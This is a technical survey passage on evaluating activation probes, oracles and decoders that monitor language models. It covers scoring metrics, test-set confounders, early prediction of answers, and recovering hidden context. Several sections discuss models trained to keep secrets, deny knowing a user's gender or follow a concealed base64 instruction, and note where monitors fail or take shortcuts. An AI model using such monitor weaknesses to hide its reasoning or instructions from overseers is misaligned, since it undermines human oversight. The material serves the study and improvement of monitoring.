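All the margins are negative. The oracle answers "No" ten times and is right five times, so its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 50 percent.

AUROC (also written ROC AUC or AUC) is the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. There are 5 × 5 = 25 positive-negative pairs here. Runs 1 and 2 outrank all five negatives, runs 4 and 5 outrank four each, and run 7 outranks three. That makes 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. The oracle's scores separate the cases quite well, but its cut-off is in the wrong place.

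The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that get a "Yes", and the true-negative rate is the share of negative cases that get a "No". Some researchers multiply the two and call the product g-mean². For this oracle, g-mean² is 0 × 1 = 0.

The easiest way to calculate AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is to go down the list from the highest margin and note the precision at each positive case. Precision is the share of positives among the cases so far. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, and their average, the AUPRC, is 0.85.

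The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the monitor's probability of "Yes" and y is the label. Lower is better. This oracle gets 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50 percent" every time.

Now add 2 to every margin, which leaves the order unchanged:

| Score | Original margins | Margins plus 2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| True-positive rate × true-negative rate | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
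| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Bauer and colleagues found a real case like this in activation oracles built on Qwen models, which often answer "No" whatever the question. Earlier work had reported that activation oracles did little better than chance at tasks such as detecting sycophancy. On a task about sycophancy in a chain of thought, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC also changed much less than accuracy when Bauer and colleagues reworded the question, and they recommend it as the default for yes/no tests.

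### What each score hides

Accuracy depends on how common the behaviour is. On Oldfield and colleagues' test set, the hint rarely made the difference for Gemma-4-31B, so a monitor that always answered "No" would be right 81 percent of the time without detecting anything.

This monitor would score 0 on the product of the two rates. Ivanova and colleagues prefer the product to the more common F1 score because F1 ignores true negatives, and in their tests both kinds of error matter equally. One of their own monitors, a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, also scored 0 because it predicted in every case that the reasoning was about to end. But the product doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes, since 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 are both 0.36. It also depends on the cut-off, which Ivanova and colleagues choose on separate validation data and which may not suit new data.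 In another of their tests, an attention probe scored almost 0 on the product in an unfamiliar domain, although its AUROC was about 0.6.

AUROC needs no cut-off, so it can't show whether anyone could find a good one. It also doesn't reflect how many alarms would be false if the behaviour were rare. When labels come from single runs, randomness in the model's answers limits how high AUROC can go. Suppose the model answers B in 70 percent of runs on half of the stories and in 30 percent on the other half, and a monitor gives every story in the first half the same high score and every other story the same low score. The first half then contains 70 percent of the B runs and 30 percent of the A runs. The monitor ranks a random B run above a random A run with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ties them with probability 0.42. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, even though it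 separates the two groups of stories perfectly.

AUROC also depends on which cases researchers compare. Denamganaï calculates it within each conversation and then averages the results, which amounts to allowing a different alarm threshold for each conversation. A monitor in use normally has one threshold for all conversations, so the AUROC over the pooled conversations is the better guide to its performance. The pooled AUROC can be lower if scores run high in some conversations and low in others.

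Comparing AUPRC across datasets can mislead, because the score a monitor would get by guessing equals the share of positive cases. Oldfield and colleagues asked the target models, without training them for the task, whether their answer would have changed. Qwen3-14B got an AUPRC of 0.36, against about 0.29 for guessing, and Gemma-4-31B got 0.46, against about 0.19. AUROC shows the difference between the models more clearly, at 0.64 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma.

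The Brier score is the only one of the five that measures whether the probabilities are right, but it also depends on how well the monitor separates the cases. A Brier score of 0.32 does not show that adding a constant would remove most of the error. A calibration curve does, because it plots how often a monitor is right against how confident it was. Boppana and colleagues draw such curves for their attention probes and find that accuracy and confidence are close. Labels from single runs limit the Brier score too. If the model answers A in 70 percent of runs, a monitor that correctly gives A a probability of 0.7 still scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.

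### Subtracting what guesswork can achieve

An accuracy of 55 percent is poor on a yes/no question and respectable on a question with four options. A chance-adjusted score puts both on one scale, usually as

(S − c) / (1 − c)

where S is the raw score and c is what guessing achieves. With four options, 55 percent becomes 0.40. With two, it becomes 0.10. Bauer and colleagues report chance-adjusted scores for AObench, their set of eleven tests for activation oracles. The original training method gets 0.244 on average and their improved one 0.435. An average like this can hide weak spots, and on the test of how specific the oracle's answers are, the improved method only gets 0.205. For free-form answers it is also unclear what c should be, because nobody can list all the possible guesses.

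Sometimes the question gives the answer away. Denamganaï's monitors have to pick out a true one- or two-sentence account of a conversation from a line-up with up to eight false ones. A language model made the false accounts by editing the true one, so they may share some oddity that it lacks. To measure how much this helps, Denamganaï runs every monitor again with evidence from a different conversation and the same line-up. The resulting AUROC is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain from the evidence is

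gain = (AUROC − floor) / (1 − floor)

Measuring each monitor's gain over its floor can reverse a ranking. With the true account reworded, a monitor that compared texts using an NLA's reconstructor had an AUROC of 0.721, while a language model that read the NLA's descriptions had 0.591. Their floors were 0.699 and 0.533, so the first monitor's gain was only about 7 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second's was about 12 percent.

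The floor can be too low when a monitor can guess the label from the question and hint alone. In another experiment, Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with hints and used a run without the hint to label the cause. In the positive cases, the hint pointed to a wrong option, which the model then chose. In the negative cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model had given without it, which was usually right. A monitor that could answer the questions could therefore name the hint as the cause whenever the hinted option was wrong. On questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, this shortcut gives an AUROC of 0.82 without any information about the model. Shuffling also changes the question the monitor receives, so the shortcut no longer works, the floor stays low, and the shortcut's contribution to the score counts as gain.

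### Balancing the test set

Denamganaï solves this by scoring the monitors again on cases where every hint points to a wrong option, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. The trick then scores exactly 0.5. Ivanova and colleagues solved the same problem by making every hint in their final version point to the correct answer. When they allowed hints to point to wrong answers, text monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model had got the question right.

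A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label but isn't what the test is meant to measure. Length is a common one. A long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end than a short one, so a monitor could predict the end by counting tokens. Ivanova and colleagues therefore sort the test cases into bands of 500 tokens and keep equal numbers of positives and negatives in each band, so that knowing the band doesn't help predict the label. In their test of whether a chain of thought is longer than usual for its prompt, they pair examples that are long for their prompt with examples that are short for theirs but similar in absolute length, which leaves an average length difference of 2.4 percent.

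The identity of the prompt is another confounder. If one puzzle nearly always produces positive cases, a monitor can score well by recognising the puzzle. The researchers therefore also balance the cases within each prompt, so that the numbers of positives and negatives differ by at most one. It also helps to keep all runs of a story on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Oldfield and colleagues do with the two hinted versions of each Scruples story. Otherwise a monitor could learn the model's judgement of a story in training and reproduce it in the test.

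In their test of when reasoning will end, Ivanova and colleagues do not balance the training data in this way, so a probe may still learn to rely on length. Relying on length does not raise its test score, however. Balancing has no effect on text inversion, the decoding of nearby text.

Researchers can only balance the features they think of, and some are hard to separate from the behaviour. For example, a hint is more likely to sway an undecided model. Ivanova and colleagues measured this with forced answers and found that a score based only on the model's uncertainty detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.83. They left this shortcut in the test and warn about it. The oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested also had an AUROC of 0.83 for sycophancy. Their benchmark's sycophancy test also draws on Scruples, so the oracle may have been detecting indecision at least part of the time.

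## Predicting what the model will answer

Activation monitors predict an answer best when the model has to pick from a few options and has already computed its choice. They are less accurate when the model still has steps to complete, or when the output is a number or a series of actions.

### Multiple-choice answers during reasoning

Boppana and colleagues tested how early in a chain of thought a monitor can predict the model's final answer. Their two main target models were DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The questions were all multiple choice with four options, and came from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with the faulty questions marked, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

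At each point in the reasoning, the researchers compared predictions from an attention probe, a forced answer and a text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the reasoning so far. They trained the probes only on MMLU, using chains of thought cut off at random lengths. The table gives the accuracy of the best layer's probe, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. The distilled models are smaller ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

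| Target model | Questions | Average accuracy | Course of the accuracy during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 88% | High early on, then level |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 68% | Much lower at first, then a gradual rise |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 51% | Gradual rise |
| Distilled, 32B | MMLU | 73% | Flat, then a late rise |
| Distilled, 14B | MMLU | 72% | Flat, then a late rise |
| Distilled, 7B | MMLU | 64% | Flat, then a late rise |
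| Distilled, 1.5B | MMLU | 55% | Near chance, then a sharp rise in the second half |

Chance accuracy on MMLU is about 28 percent. On DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe that read one token at a time reached 32 percent, while the attention probe reached 88 percent. Boppana and colleagues conclude that most tokens' activations don't hold the answer, so a probe has to search the whole sequence for the ones that do.

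On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were far more accurate than the text monitor at the start, and the monitor caught up as the model wrote more. On GPQA, all three started low and improved at similar rates, at least for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers describe the starting level on GPQA as around chance, but their figures suggest it was somewhat higher. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40 percent of the time, whereas two independent random guesses would both be wrong about 56 percent of the time.

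Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, because the model writes as if it were still deciding even though its activations already indicate its answer. Part of the gap probably comes from the text monitor's prompt, which told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option. A monitor allowed to work out the answer would probably have done better on easy questions, where the model's answer is usually correct.

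In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90 percent confident in one option from the start and never dropped below that. On one of these questions, which asked for a term from history, the probe favoured B before the model had written a word, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe sometimes switched options after becoming confident. On a question about Python, its confidence rose to 90 percent for an option that would have been right in an older version of the language. At step 38 the model mentioned the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

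Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to cut reasoning short. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 percent and took the probe's prediction as the answer. They report that this reduced token use by 68 percent on MMLU while keeping 97 percent of the original accuracy, and by 33 percent on GPQA with no loss of accuracy. So the reasoning they cut would have done little to improve the answers.

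### What it means for an answer to be settled

When software samples tokens at random, the highest accuracy a monitor can reach tends to rise as the model writes more of its reasoning. An answer is statistically settled once the model is almost certain to give it if it continues from that point. If this happens early in the reasoning, a monitor can in principle predict the answer correctly at that stage.

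A probe can fail to predict an answer even when the answer can be worked out from the prompt. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters to predict the final answer from a single activation, on 12 kinds of task. In one task, the target model had to count how often a digit appeared in a list and say whether the total was even or odd. A model that counts reliably will give the same answer in almost every run, so anyone who does the counting can predict it from the prompt. But the adapters' accuracy stayed near 50 percent until the model had counted the last digit, and then jumped above 90 percent.

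So the answer was predictable from the start, but the model had not computed it yet, and a small probe can't do the missing steps itself. A probe can predict an answer early when the model has already worked it out and is unlikely to change it in the rest of its text. This fits the difference between MMLU and GPQA described above. MMLU mostly tests recall, which a large model can often do while it reads the question, whereas GPQA takes several steps. Xu and colleagues likewise found that early activations roughly indicated the answer on simpler tasks, though the predictions only became stable near the end.

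A probe can also get a high score by reading the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with logic puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates before it answers. They trained separate probes for the candidate that the model would name next and for its final answer, and tested both just before the model named a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 97 percent of the time (chance was 23 percent), and the final-answer probe was right 22 percent of the time (chance was 19 percent). Near the end of the reasoning, accuracy on the final answer rose from chance level at 16 tokens before the model wrote it to 39 percent at four tokens and 86 percent at one token. A probe tested only at that last position would therefore score well mostly by reading the next word.

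This doesn't seem to explain the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with an attention probe over the whole chain of thought. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next option mentioned. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer 12 percent, so it was not simply solving the questions. The puzzles and the MMLU test differ in model, task, type of probe and choice of positions, and Han and colleagues could not establish which of these differences reversed the result.

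A probe may also read information that plays no part in producing the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for signs that models plan a line of text before writing it. Most of the models it tested, including every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters, had information at the line break that was compatible with a plan, but still relied on the last word of the previous line as they wrote. This matters when someone takes an accurate probe as evidence that the model has made a decision, but not when a monitor only has to predict the output.

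### Whether the answer will be correct

Some probes predict whether the answer will be correct without predicting what it will be. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read one activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and for those that it got wrong (μ₀). The probe's direction is the difference between the two averages, and its score for a new activation h is how far h lies along that direction from the midpoint:

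w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) · w / ‖w‖

They computed the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and then tested it on other datasets without retraining. One comparison was a classifier that had only a numerical summary of the question's text, and had learned from TriviaQA which questions the model tends to get right. The other was the model's own confidence, which it stated as a percentage when asked. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models:

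| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The classifier that read only the question text did better than the probe on TriviaQA for the other five models. It lost most of its advantage on new kinds of question, which suggests it had learned which trivia topics each model was good at. The probe's direction generalised better, and about 160 training questions were enough for it to work fairly well. The questions to which some models replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores, so the direction may measure something like confidence.

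The exception was GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. The probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models, and more training questions from TriviaQA did not help. The same probe did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone does not explain the failure. Directions computed from GSM8K itself did reasonably well on other GSM8K problems, so the activations do carry some information about success on GSM8K, but the probe trained on TriviaQA did not pick it up. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may use different internal mechanisms to check recalled facts and to check reasoning. Another possible explanation is that success on a word problem depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads the activation.

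The researchers list several limitations. They labelled each question from a single answer and chose the layer using TriviaQA alone, so a different layer might suit mathematics better. A more flexible probe might find information that a single direction misses. The models answered only 11 to 44 percent of the GSM8K problems correctly, and the researchers used no special prompting for reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that write out long solutions.

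*What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports a better result on mathematics. A student model works on a problem and writes a question for a teacher model. Before the student sees the teacher's reply, a probe predicts how often the student will be right. The Brier score was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. These scores should be compared with the models' success rates, because a forecaster that always predicted 86 percent for a model that was right 86 percent of the time would also score 0.12. The probe also has more information than the problem alone, because it reads the activations after the student has written a question about what it is missing.

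### Asking an oracle for the answer

Activation oracles have done much worse at predicting the model's answers. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli and colleagues tested the published oracle for Qwen3-32B on stories from Scruples. They gave it activations from the tokens just before the model's response and asked whether the model would answer A or B. The oracle's AUROC was 0.55.

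This is a poor result for an easy case. The researchers had selected stories where the model reliably answered A without a hint and B with one, so an oracle could have predicted every answer by noticing the hint. The oracle's tendency to say "No" can't explain the failure, because AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. But the dataset had only ten prompts with a hint and ten without. If the A/B test used each of them once, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.13, so the result is compatible with a weak ability to predict the answers.

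In another experiment, the target model had to solve arithmetic problems without a chain of thought. The oracle received activations either from the whole prompt or only from the formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. It kept giving the same invented numbers, with "10" and "12" appearing for every problem, whether the correct result was 138 or −8369.

Jakkli and colleagues caution that the oracle may have a strong bias towards certain numbers, with the right one high on its list of alternatives. They did not check this thoroughly. The activations may also not contain the full answer yet, because a model that writes numbers one digit at a time only needs the first digit or the minus sign at that point and can compute the rest later. That would explain why an oracle misses the last digits of −8369, but not why it answers "12".

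The oracle was better at predicting single words. Its F1 score (which combines precision with the share of correct tokens found) for naming the next token in a chain of thought was about 38 percent. A language model given the same short piece of text, without activations, scored about 30 percent. The task is similar to the oracle's training, in which the correct answer to most examples was nearby text.

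AObench, the set of tests from Bauer and colleagues, includes a task in which an oracle predicts a model's answer to an MMLU question. The correct label is the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning and forced it to respond. This is fairer to the oracle than using the final answer, which may depend on reasoning the model has not done yet. In another AObench task, the oracle reports the numbers in an equation. An oracle could do well by recovering the text of the equation, even if it could not predict the result. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles specifically on the tasks from Ivanova and colleagues, which include predicting when reasoning will end, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

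### An agent's next moves

An agent's sequence of actions is a longer output than a single letter, though each action may still be a choice from a short list. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on a grid with walls, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time. They trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the activations of three formatting tokens, taken either just before the model began to reason or just after it finished.

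The decoder had to predict all ten moves at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to infer plausible later ones. A prediction of N moves counted as correct only if the first N all matched the agent's moves.

The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time using activations from after the reasoning, and 41.5 percent of the time using activations from before it. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences of moves. The best results, all using activations from before the reasoning, were 7.3 percent for five moves, 5.0 percent for six and 3.8 percent for seven.

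These percentages are well above random guessing, which would get five moves right about once in a thousand tries. But random guessing is a weak comparison, because routes to a goal contain many straight stretches. If the decoder had an independent 41.5 percent chance of getting each move right, it would get all of the first five right only 1.2 percent of the time. It did better than that, and when it got the first five right, it got the sixth right 68 percent of the time. So its successes were concentrated in some routes, probably the simple ones.

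The later moves were also less certain than the first, because the agent chose each move separately, with some randomness, and a chance early move could change the rest of the route. That doesn't explain the misses on the very next move. Arghal and colleagues note that after reasoning the model gave its chosen action a probability close to 1, yet the decoder still missed about a third of these moves. The information must have been available to the model, but it may have been at tokens or layers that the decoder didn't read.

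Reasoning improved predictions of up to four moves but worsened longer ones. Other probes, trained to reconstruct the grid from the activations, identified about 75 percent of the cells correctly before reasoning and 60 percent after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the general layout towards the next action. If so, the decoder may make some of its longer predictions by inferring a sensible route from the situation, without detecting any plan. To check this, they compared decoders of different sizes. A larger decoder should be better at working out routes, but four layers were not consistently better than two.

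### Forecasting a whole answer

Researchers can't list every possible free-form answer in advance, so they usually predict some general property of the answer. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained simple probes on the model's prompt activations to predict features of the coming response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps and the choice of character in a story. Each feature needs its own labels and probe.

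He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, predicted a summary of the whole answer instead. Their main target model was Qwen3.5-9B. For a prompt x and one randomly sampled answer s of T tokens, the summary is the average of the answer's activations a_t at one layer:

A(x, s) = (1/T) Σ_t a_t

The researchers trained what they call metamodels to predict the average of A(x, s) over several answers to the same prompt, using only activations from the prompt. The training data had 500,000 prompts from real conversations, with four answers each. They scored the forecasts with R², which has the same formula as the fraction of variance explained for natural language autoencoders. A linear metamodel reached 0.78 on new prompts of the same kind. A neural network reached 0.87, or 0.88 when given the activation of every prompt token. On two datasets not used in training, the network that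 had reached 0.87 scored 0.73 and 0.68.

An R² of 0.87 means that the forecasts explain 87 percent of the variance in the answer summaries, not that they contain 87 percent of what the answers will say. Averaging removes the order of the tokens, and answers to different prompts differ in obvious ways such as topic, language and format, which the prompt often determines. The forecasts can identify a prompt fairly well. On one of the new datasets, the closest of 2,660 answer summaries to the forecast belonged to the right prompt 53 percent of the time. This result doesn't show whether a forecast can distinguish a harmless answer from a harmful one to the same question.

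To test how well the forecasts predict behaviour, the researchers used WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that can make AI models behave unexpectedly. They trained linear probes to detect kinds of behaviour, such as deception, from the activations of real answers, then applied the probes to the forecasts. In all four groups of behaviour tested, probes applied to the neural network's forecasts had a higher AUPRC than classifiers that predicted the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, although some of the gains were small.

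A forecast made before the answer begins gives the same score to all four sampled answers, so it can identify a risky prompt but not which answer will be bad. He and Jiralerspong also trained metamodels to forecast the spread of possible answers, but these did not consistently predict behaviour better than the average did. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, produced the behaviour labels, which were not extensively checked against human judgements.

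The forecasts depended little on the target model's own activations. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, reading the same prompts predicted Qwen3.5-9B's answer summaries with an R² of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B's own activations and the same amount of training data. For Gemma-4-12B, a model from a different company, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85. Most of what these metamodels predict therefore seems to follow from the prompt in a way that another language model can also detect.

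## Recovering the context that shaped an answer

The metamodels of He and Jiralerspong use a prompt's activations to forecast the answer. Other monitors are built to recover the context instead. That context may be a hint or system prompt that the monitor does not receive, or a gap in the text, such as a missing measurement needed to solve a puzzle. Researchers also test for facts trained into the model's weights, such as a persona or a secret word, which can shape every answer without appearing in any prompt.

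### Hidden instructions and secret words

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of model that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B play the game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. Other Gemma models were trained to tailor their answers to a user of one gender while denying knowing the user's gender. The third kind is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that receives an extra instruction in base64, a standard code for writing data as letters and digits. It follows the instruction without revealing it.

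The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. The researchers gave each oracle the activations from a prompt that demanded the secret, then asked the oracle a direct question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" They wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

The oracle identified the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best older method that reads activations. It also beat the older methods on the base64 instruction, where it scored 59 percent compared with 52 percent, and on gender, where it was right 97 percent of the time. For monitoring, the comparison with methods that use no activations is more important. The best of these starts a user message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model complete it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the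 three tasks.

The score on secret words depends a lot on which activations the oracle receives. A single activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than activations from the whole prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also found that an NLA's descriptions mention the secret word far more often at that token than anywhere else. Bauer and colleagues scored 47 percent with one activation from a Qwen3-8B version of the game, before discarding answers on which repeated samples disagreed.

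The word and the gender exist only in the weights, so nobody could recover them from the prompt alone. Karvonen and colleagues write that this is also true of the hidden instruction, but that instruction is in the transcript in base64, and a text monitor with a decoder could read it.

### Text inversion

Suppose an oracle receives activations from the reply "It be blue, matey" and reports that the assistant talks like a pirate. It may have detected the system prompt's instruction, or it may have reconstructed the word "matey" from the activations and drawn the same conclusion any reader would. The second route, called text inversion, is likely because most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words around an activation. Karvonen and colleagues supplied only one activation in two thirds of their yes/no training examples, partly because an oracle with activations from a whole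 passage could solve many of these tasks by text inversion.

Text inversion is acceptable if the monitor's job is to recover text it doesn't have. But it makes the monitor's correct answers ambiguous when someone wants to know what the model concluded from the text, or whether the model registered something at all.

Some attempts to rule out text inversion are weaker than they look. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) had an oracle read the activations of five tokens at a time while a model deliberated between "walk" and "drive". If the oracle were only repeating words from those tokens, it should have output "walk" mainly when the word was among them. It output "walk" in 2 of the 8 cases where the word was present and in 64 of the 102 where it was absent. This excludes the crudest form of text inversion. However, activations also carry information from earlier tokens, and both words occurred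 within 25 tokens in 81 percent of cases. The surrounding text may have favoured walking, which a text monitor could also have detected.

An oracle is a capable language model that can answer from its own knowledge. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues examined Qwen3 models, which withhold facts about topics censored in China. When an oracle built on Qwen3 reveals something about Tiananmen Square in 1989, it may have read the fact from the activations or recalled it from its own training. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received only the transcript did about as well on most prompts. The oracle sometimes revealed more with no activations at all, apparently because training it as an oracle had loosened the censorship. The researchers recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

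### The privileged-information study

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) systematically tests whether such methods need activations. It calls information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

One experiment compared two methods that use a copy of the target model to decode its activations. Pan and colleagues' decoder is a trained copy, and it received the activations of every token at one layer. Patchscopes, an older method, inserts a single activation into an untrained copy. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B.

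The first task came from earlier work on these methods. The target processes a text that names something, such as the United States, and the method has to supply a related fact, such as its currency. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues compared the two methods with an ordinary copy of the model that received the text and the question but no activations.

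They also tested whether text inversion could produce the same scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from the target's activations at layer 15, then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the reconstructed text and the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama. The figures for the two methods that read activations are averages over layers 1 to 15.

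| Fact to supply | Patchscopes | Trained decoder | Original text, no activations | Reconstructed text, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31 | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Food's country | 21 | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 73 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's company | 32 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 28 | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 38 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

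On average, the trained decoder did no better than the same model reading the text. For Ministral it did worse, at 61 percent compared with 68. The decoder was significantly better on the two questions about athletes, but the ordinary model tends to write longer answers, and some of these may not have reached the right word within 20 tokens.

The reconstructed text worked as well as the original, so the activations contained enough of the text for another model to rebuild it and answer from the result. The decoder may not work this way, but its score on this task is not evidence that it does anything more. Reconstruction from a single activation was less accurate, but it beat Patchscopes at the same layer for five of the six facts.

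Both models in this test have learned that the United States uses the dollar, so a correct answer could come from either. To separate the target model's knowledge from that of the model reading its activations, Li and colleagues made up people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. They trained only the target on biographies and interviews about these people. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes suit the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third they invented both the names and the attributes. They then repeated the test on the third version twice, first with both models trained on the personas and then with only the reading model trained on them. The percentages below are averages over the six attributes.

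| Personas | Trained on the personas | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | Target | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Attributes shuffled | Target | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Everything invented | Target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything invented | Target and reading model | not given | 35 | 24 |
| Everything invented | Reading model | not given | 37 | 27 |

When the attributes suit the names, a model can guess a person's country from the name alone. Shuffling the attributes removes this clue, and the decoder's accuracy fell from 33 to 4 percent. Its answers for the shuffled personas matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. Patchscopes still scored 12 percent, mainly on sports and board games. It gets one attempt per layer of the model and is marked correct if any attempt is right, so it can be right by luck when there are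 few plausible answers.

In the last row, the target had learned nothing about the personas, so a faithful decoder would have had nothing to report. The decoder still scored 27 percent, slightly more than the 24 percent in the fourth row, where the target had learned about them. It could have recovered the name from the activations and supplied the rest itself. Guessing may also account for part of both scores, because the fourth row's dataset had at most ten values per attribute. The 24 percent is therefore not evidence that the decoder read what the target had learned. A linear probe on the same activations reached only about 25 percent, so there may have been little for any method to read.

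Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with 100 personas of their own, with better results. The target was given only "My name is" and the name. Oracles for openly available models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Text inversion yields only the name here, and the oracles had not learned the personas, so their correct answers probably drew on information from the target's weights. The targets' own knowledge was fragile, since they answered over 80 percent of open questions about the personas correctly but only about 55 percent of yes/no questions on the same facts, where guessing gets 50 percent.

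### Facts that the transcript settles

On the first of these tasks, a perfect text monitor would have left the decoder no room to improve. Denamganaï proves a general version of this limit. Let Y be a fact, T the transcript up to some token, h an activation at that token, and Z any description written from h alone. The uncertainty about Y, measured in bits, is its entropy H(Y). The information that X holds about Y is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

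I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If the transcript settles Y, then H(Y | T) = 0 and the transcript holds all H(Y) bits. The model computes h from the transcript and its weights. As long as the weights are independent of the conversation, h can hold information about Y only by way of T. Processing a signal can lose information about Y but cannot create any, so

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

Suppose that half of all conversations have a system prompt telling the model to act like a pirate. The full transcript then supplies 1 bit about whether a given conversation has that prompt. If the activation amounts to a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the prompt is present, it supplies 0.53 bits, and no description of the activation can supply more. Someone who already has the full transcript learns nothing more about the prompt from the activation or its description. In Denamganaï's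 tests on facts of this kind, a language model reading the transcript separated true accounts from false ones almost perfectly, while monitors reading NLA descriptions separated them poorly.

The limit does not apply if the monitor lacks part of the text. A question about the colour of the sky does not reveal that a hidden system prompt mentions pirates, but the model's activations on that question may. Tests of hidden prompts create this situation, but it is probably rarer in practice, because whoever records a model's activations usually has the text it processed.

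The limit also doesn't apply to facts trained into the weights, such as the secret words in Taboo. Activations can provide information about these facts to a monitor without access to the weights. A monitor with access could in principle run the model on the transcript and compute every activation, so recorded activations would add no information. The same is true of facts about the model's processing that the transcript doesn't settle, such as whether a hint caused the answer.

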